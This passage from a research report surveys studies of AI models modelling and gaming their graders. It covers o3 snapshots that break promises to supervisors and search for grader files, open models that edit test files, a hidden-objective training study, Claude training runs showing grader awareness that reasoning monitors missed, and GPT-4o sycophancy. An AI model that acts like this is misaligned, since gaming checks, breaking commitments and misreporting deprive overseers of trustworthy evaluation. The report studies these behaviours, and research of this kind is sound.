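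It is less clear that this reasoning changed what the model did. In a scenario about a survey of the model's ambitions, the snapshots' reasoning covered more and more things that might earn reward, but their rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started. Successful reward hacking in the training environments also stayed very rare.

Written reasoning is also unreliable evidence once training continues. Between the end of this run and the released o3, metagaming in the log scenario fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model had learned to be honest for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. On the impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

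It is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in another sample.

### The grader gap

Testing whether a model's belief about its grader drives its behaviour requires changing the belief and observing how the model then behaves. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, working at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models for deception. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

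A hint in the prompt can sometimes change the belief. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, describes a case in which a user asked a late o3 snapshot for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But a capable model may disbelieve such a hint, or take it for a test and do what it thinks the testers want, so the team trained the belief into the model.

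The researchers first invented a world in which the grader prefers one harmless coding habit and another party prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A language model wrote about 4,600 documents on each party's preference, including blog posts, internal memos and academic papers. The documents described the preferences but never showed an AI acting on them, because the model being tested might then just copy the behaviour. One copy of that model was trained on these documents, and a second on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers counted how often each used the habit.

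Let R be the share of solutions that have the habit f, and write G for the grader and D for the other party. The grader gap is

R(G prefers f, D prefers the opposite) − R(G prefers the opposite, D prefers f)

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the other party, and zero for one that ignores both.

The planted documents need to include a party whose preference opposes the grader's. In early trials the team planted only one preference at a time, and the models often inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that writes comprehensions because it thinks users share the grader's preference is trying to serve its users. Documents stating that users prefer loops rule out that explanation.

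For most comparisons the team used log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), instead of R, because changes in very common or very rare habits can look too small when measured in R. A rise from 90% to 99% is 2.4 on the log-odds scale, while a rise from 50% to 59% is less than 0.4.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots from the o3 run. They trained 36 copies of each snapshot to cover three coding habits and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour trended upward between the early and late snapshots against each other party, while the gaps among those three parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but weaker and more mixed on ordinary agentic programming.

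The flat lines alone don't prove that the model's bias towards its grader grew. The model might always have had a slight bias towards the grader and none between users and leadership. If later snapshots had merely learned the documents better, the grader gap would still have grown and the other gaps would have stayed near zero, as the team observed. The team examined this explanation and several others separately and concluded that none could account for the rise, though the evidence comes from one training run at one company.

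The same method gave starker results for honesty. In the new documents, either the grader favors finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership favors admitting failure honestly, or the reverse. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but the task turns out to be impossible without it. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. The early snapshot broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

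Before any of this extra training, the late snapshot broke its promise about 87% of the time, so it seems to have assumed, without being told, that its grader would reward finishing the task. One transcript supports this reading. In it, the model recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, and decided to make the promise and then break it.

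The method also identified models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained two open models on programming tasks, rewarding them only for passing unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. The table gives the grader gaps in percentage points. For the open models, each figure is the average gap against the other three parties on short Python problems.

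| Model | Behaviour measured | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, early and late in the run | Breaking a promise | 16 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before and after learning to cheat | List comprehensions | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5, before and after learning to cheat | List comprehensions | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned test files, so the open models had learned something more general than a single trick. Before seeing these figures, Redwood had also noted that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5 and showed it more openly.

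<br>

A large grader gap shows that a model will act on its belief about what the grader prefers, even against its developer's wishes. It does not show that the belief is accurate, since the preferences here were invented and the models acted on them anyway. To benefit from modelling its evaluator, a policy needs both this willingness and correct predictions of what the evaluator will approve, and nobody measured the accuracy of such predictions in these runs.

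### Learning an evaluator's biases by reading about them

A policy could base its predictions on its own rewards or on text. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested the second route in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They invented 52 biases for the reward models used in RLHF, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, preferring Python variable names in a style that Python programmers avoid, and penalising answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on a large set of documents that reported these biases as the findings of an Oxford study.

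The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, first with examples to imitate and then with reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that had those 47. The other five appeared only in the documents.

After reading the documents, the model exploited the biases about as often as before. Once it was rewarded for exploiting the 47, it began to exploit the five it had only read about. It also picked up new biases. The team gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favor needless code blocks, and asked about a different article. The model sometimes put its answer in a code block. It did this less when the report attributed the same kind of preference to other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers, so it hadn't simply become suggestible.

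These effects were much weaker when the team skipped the documents but kept the rest of the training. The knowledge from the documents therefore let the model go beyond the errors it had been rewarded for.

AI judges could be easier to predict than human raters because researchers publish their biases in great detail. Much of the evidence in this field consists of papers reporting that a named model prefers markdown or approves invented citations, often with a percentage. A policy trained on such papers could know some of its judge's errors before the judge scores any of its outputs. For example, if it had read that judges accept a bare colon as an answer, it could guess that its own judge will too.

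The training text also contains far more about people's biases than about AI judges' biases, and that material doesn't go out of date when a company releases a new model. A policy that relies on a published result about GPT-4o may predict its judge wrongly if the judge is a later model with a private prompt. But the literature on people describes people in general. Nobody publishes a paper on the tastes of the particular contractors rating a company's outputs this month, whereas a developer may well use an AI judge that researchers have tested by name.

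The effect would be weaker in practice than in the experiment. The experiment's documents were numerous, consistent and written for the purpose, while real papers on judges are a tiny part of the training text and often contradict each other, for example about length. Marks and colleagues also gave the model this objective deliberately, to test whether auditors would find it. Three teams with access to the training data found it, the fastest in 90 minutes of one researcher's time. A fourth team, which could only query the model, did not. Developers can therefore search the training data for this kind of knowledge, but outside auditors usually can't.

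### Grader awareness in Anthropic's training runs

Anthropic has looked for thoughts about graders while training its own models, and its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives examples from early snapshots. In one, the model was asked to add a promotional post to a small business's scheduling tool. The instructions didn't mention grading, but the model listed what "the grader probably checks", such as a discount code and the absence of hashtags. In another, it picked one of two equivalent ways to write a query because it seemed "more defensible".

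Anthropic found no clear cases of this in the final model's written reasoning. To look for cases that the reasoning didn't show, its researchers used a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activity at one point in a text into a short description. They sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and decoded 50 points in each. In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions referred to a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's output had mentioned one. In 0.5%, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader, though some of those prompts had mentioned grading.

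These percentages are rough, and Anthropic doesn't trust the pipeline to give precise rates. The true rate could be higher, because fifty points cover only a small part of a long episode, or lower, because the tool sometimes produces descriptions of things that aren't there.

The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, is the most relevant of these sources to AI judges. Anthropic sorted programming environments by their risk of "grader hacking," which it defines as exploiting graders that are themselves models. The model showed awareness of a grader much more often in the high-risk environments. Usually this awareness was passive, meaning the model only expected to be graded. Awareness that seemed aimed at exploiting the grader occurred almost only in those environments, and both kinds became more common as training went on. A monitor that read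 only the model's written reasoning caught far fewer cases.

The researchers then tested whether this awareness affected behaviour. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between a sentence about an assistant writing code and a similar one about an assistant exploiting an AI judge. They took the direction of this difference to represent awareness of the grader, and suppressed activity along it while the model worked.

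The model less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct, or announced that it was following the user's instructions, but its code stayed much the same. Its reward in these environments fell, most of all when the suppressed direction referred specifically to exploiting an AI judge.

In a production run with AI judges, a model's representation of its grader helped it earn reward. The habits involved are mild, but they look like the style biases found in tests on judges, and Anthropic doubts that they are desirable. A judge that reads only a summary of the work can easily mistake a show of conscientiousness for care, and the model seems to have learned to put on that show. The model's awareness of its grader was much lower in transcripts from internal use, which suggests that it could tell training from deployment.

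Anthropic ran this analysis on a different version of the model from the one it released and warns that the released model's results could differ. Awareness of the grader is also not the only cause of the three habits, because when the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the habits declined a good deal while the awareness declined only modestly.

Later cards add little on this question. The summary of Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", but it did so because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

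### What kind of grader the models had in mind

The training runs don't support the conclusion that AI judges lead to more evaluator modelling than human raters do, because much of the modelling concerned graders that were neither AI judges nor people. The grader in the planted documents was an automated system for scoring code. Redwood's two models learned to cheat against unit tests, which are short programs. The late o3 snapshot broke its promise because it expected a test script to run.

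A model can sometimes predict a grading script by reading it, if it has access to the machine the script runs on. Højmark and colleagues report that snapshots from the o3 run searched for the grader or opened its files in up to a third of samples on some tests. They also cite an evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests. An AI judge whose prompt sat in the same folder would be exposed to file searches like those in the o3 run, but a human rater would not.

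Anthropic's contrast between high-risk and low-risk environments comes closest to separating AI judges from other graders, but the environments also differ in their prompts and in what they reward. None of these studies includes a matching run graded by people. They show that frontier models can represent an evaluator and act on that representation, but they don't show whether an AI judge makes this easier, or by how much.

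### When people were the evaluators

Two episodes from April 2025 show what happened in released products when people's approval had more influence. On 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's model. Users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed plainly bad ideas, and three days later the company began to withdraw the update. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

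Individual ratings of this kind are very noisy, because people press the button for all sorts of reasons and most never press it. But a great many users like being agreed with, and the variety among millions of them gave no protection against that shared preference. Cotra had expected the same of flattery.

People also failed to catch the sycophancy before the release. The new version did well in a trial with a small share of users because they had the same preference as the users whose ratings had trained it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's manner was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because the numbers were good. Many people then exposed the problem by comparing whole conversations in public, which is a different task from rating a single reply.

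The other episode involved Chatbot Arena, which is run by LMArena. When Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model that month, it cited second place on the site's leaderboard. The ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and its answers were long, chatty and full of emoji. When the released version joined the leaderboard, it ranked around 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to suit human preference.

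Here the developer did much of the evaluator modelling. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested on the leaderboard before the launch. Testing many variants and publishing only the best score raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. With 27 equal variants, the highest score will be about two standard errors above the average. Noise in people's votes slows a policy's learning during training, but it helps a developer who can enter many times and keep the best result. If the variants differ in manner, choosing the top scorer also selects for the manner that voters like.

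Anyone could have predicted that human voters would mistakenly reward flattery, length and cheerful formatting, and a model did not need to reason about who was voting to exploit these errors. GPT-4o answered without writing out any reasoning first, so OpenAI had no written reasoning to search for the model's guesses about its users. Researchers have instead searched the reasoning and internal activity of newer models, trained largely against automatic graders, for signs that the models represent their evaluator. There is more evidence of models thinking about machine graders than about human ones partly because researchers have mostly looked where the grader was a machine.
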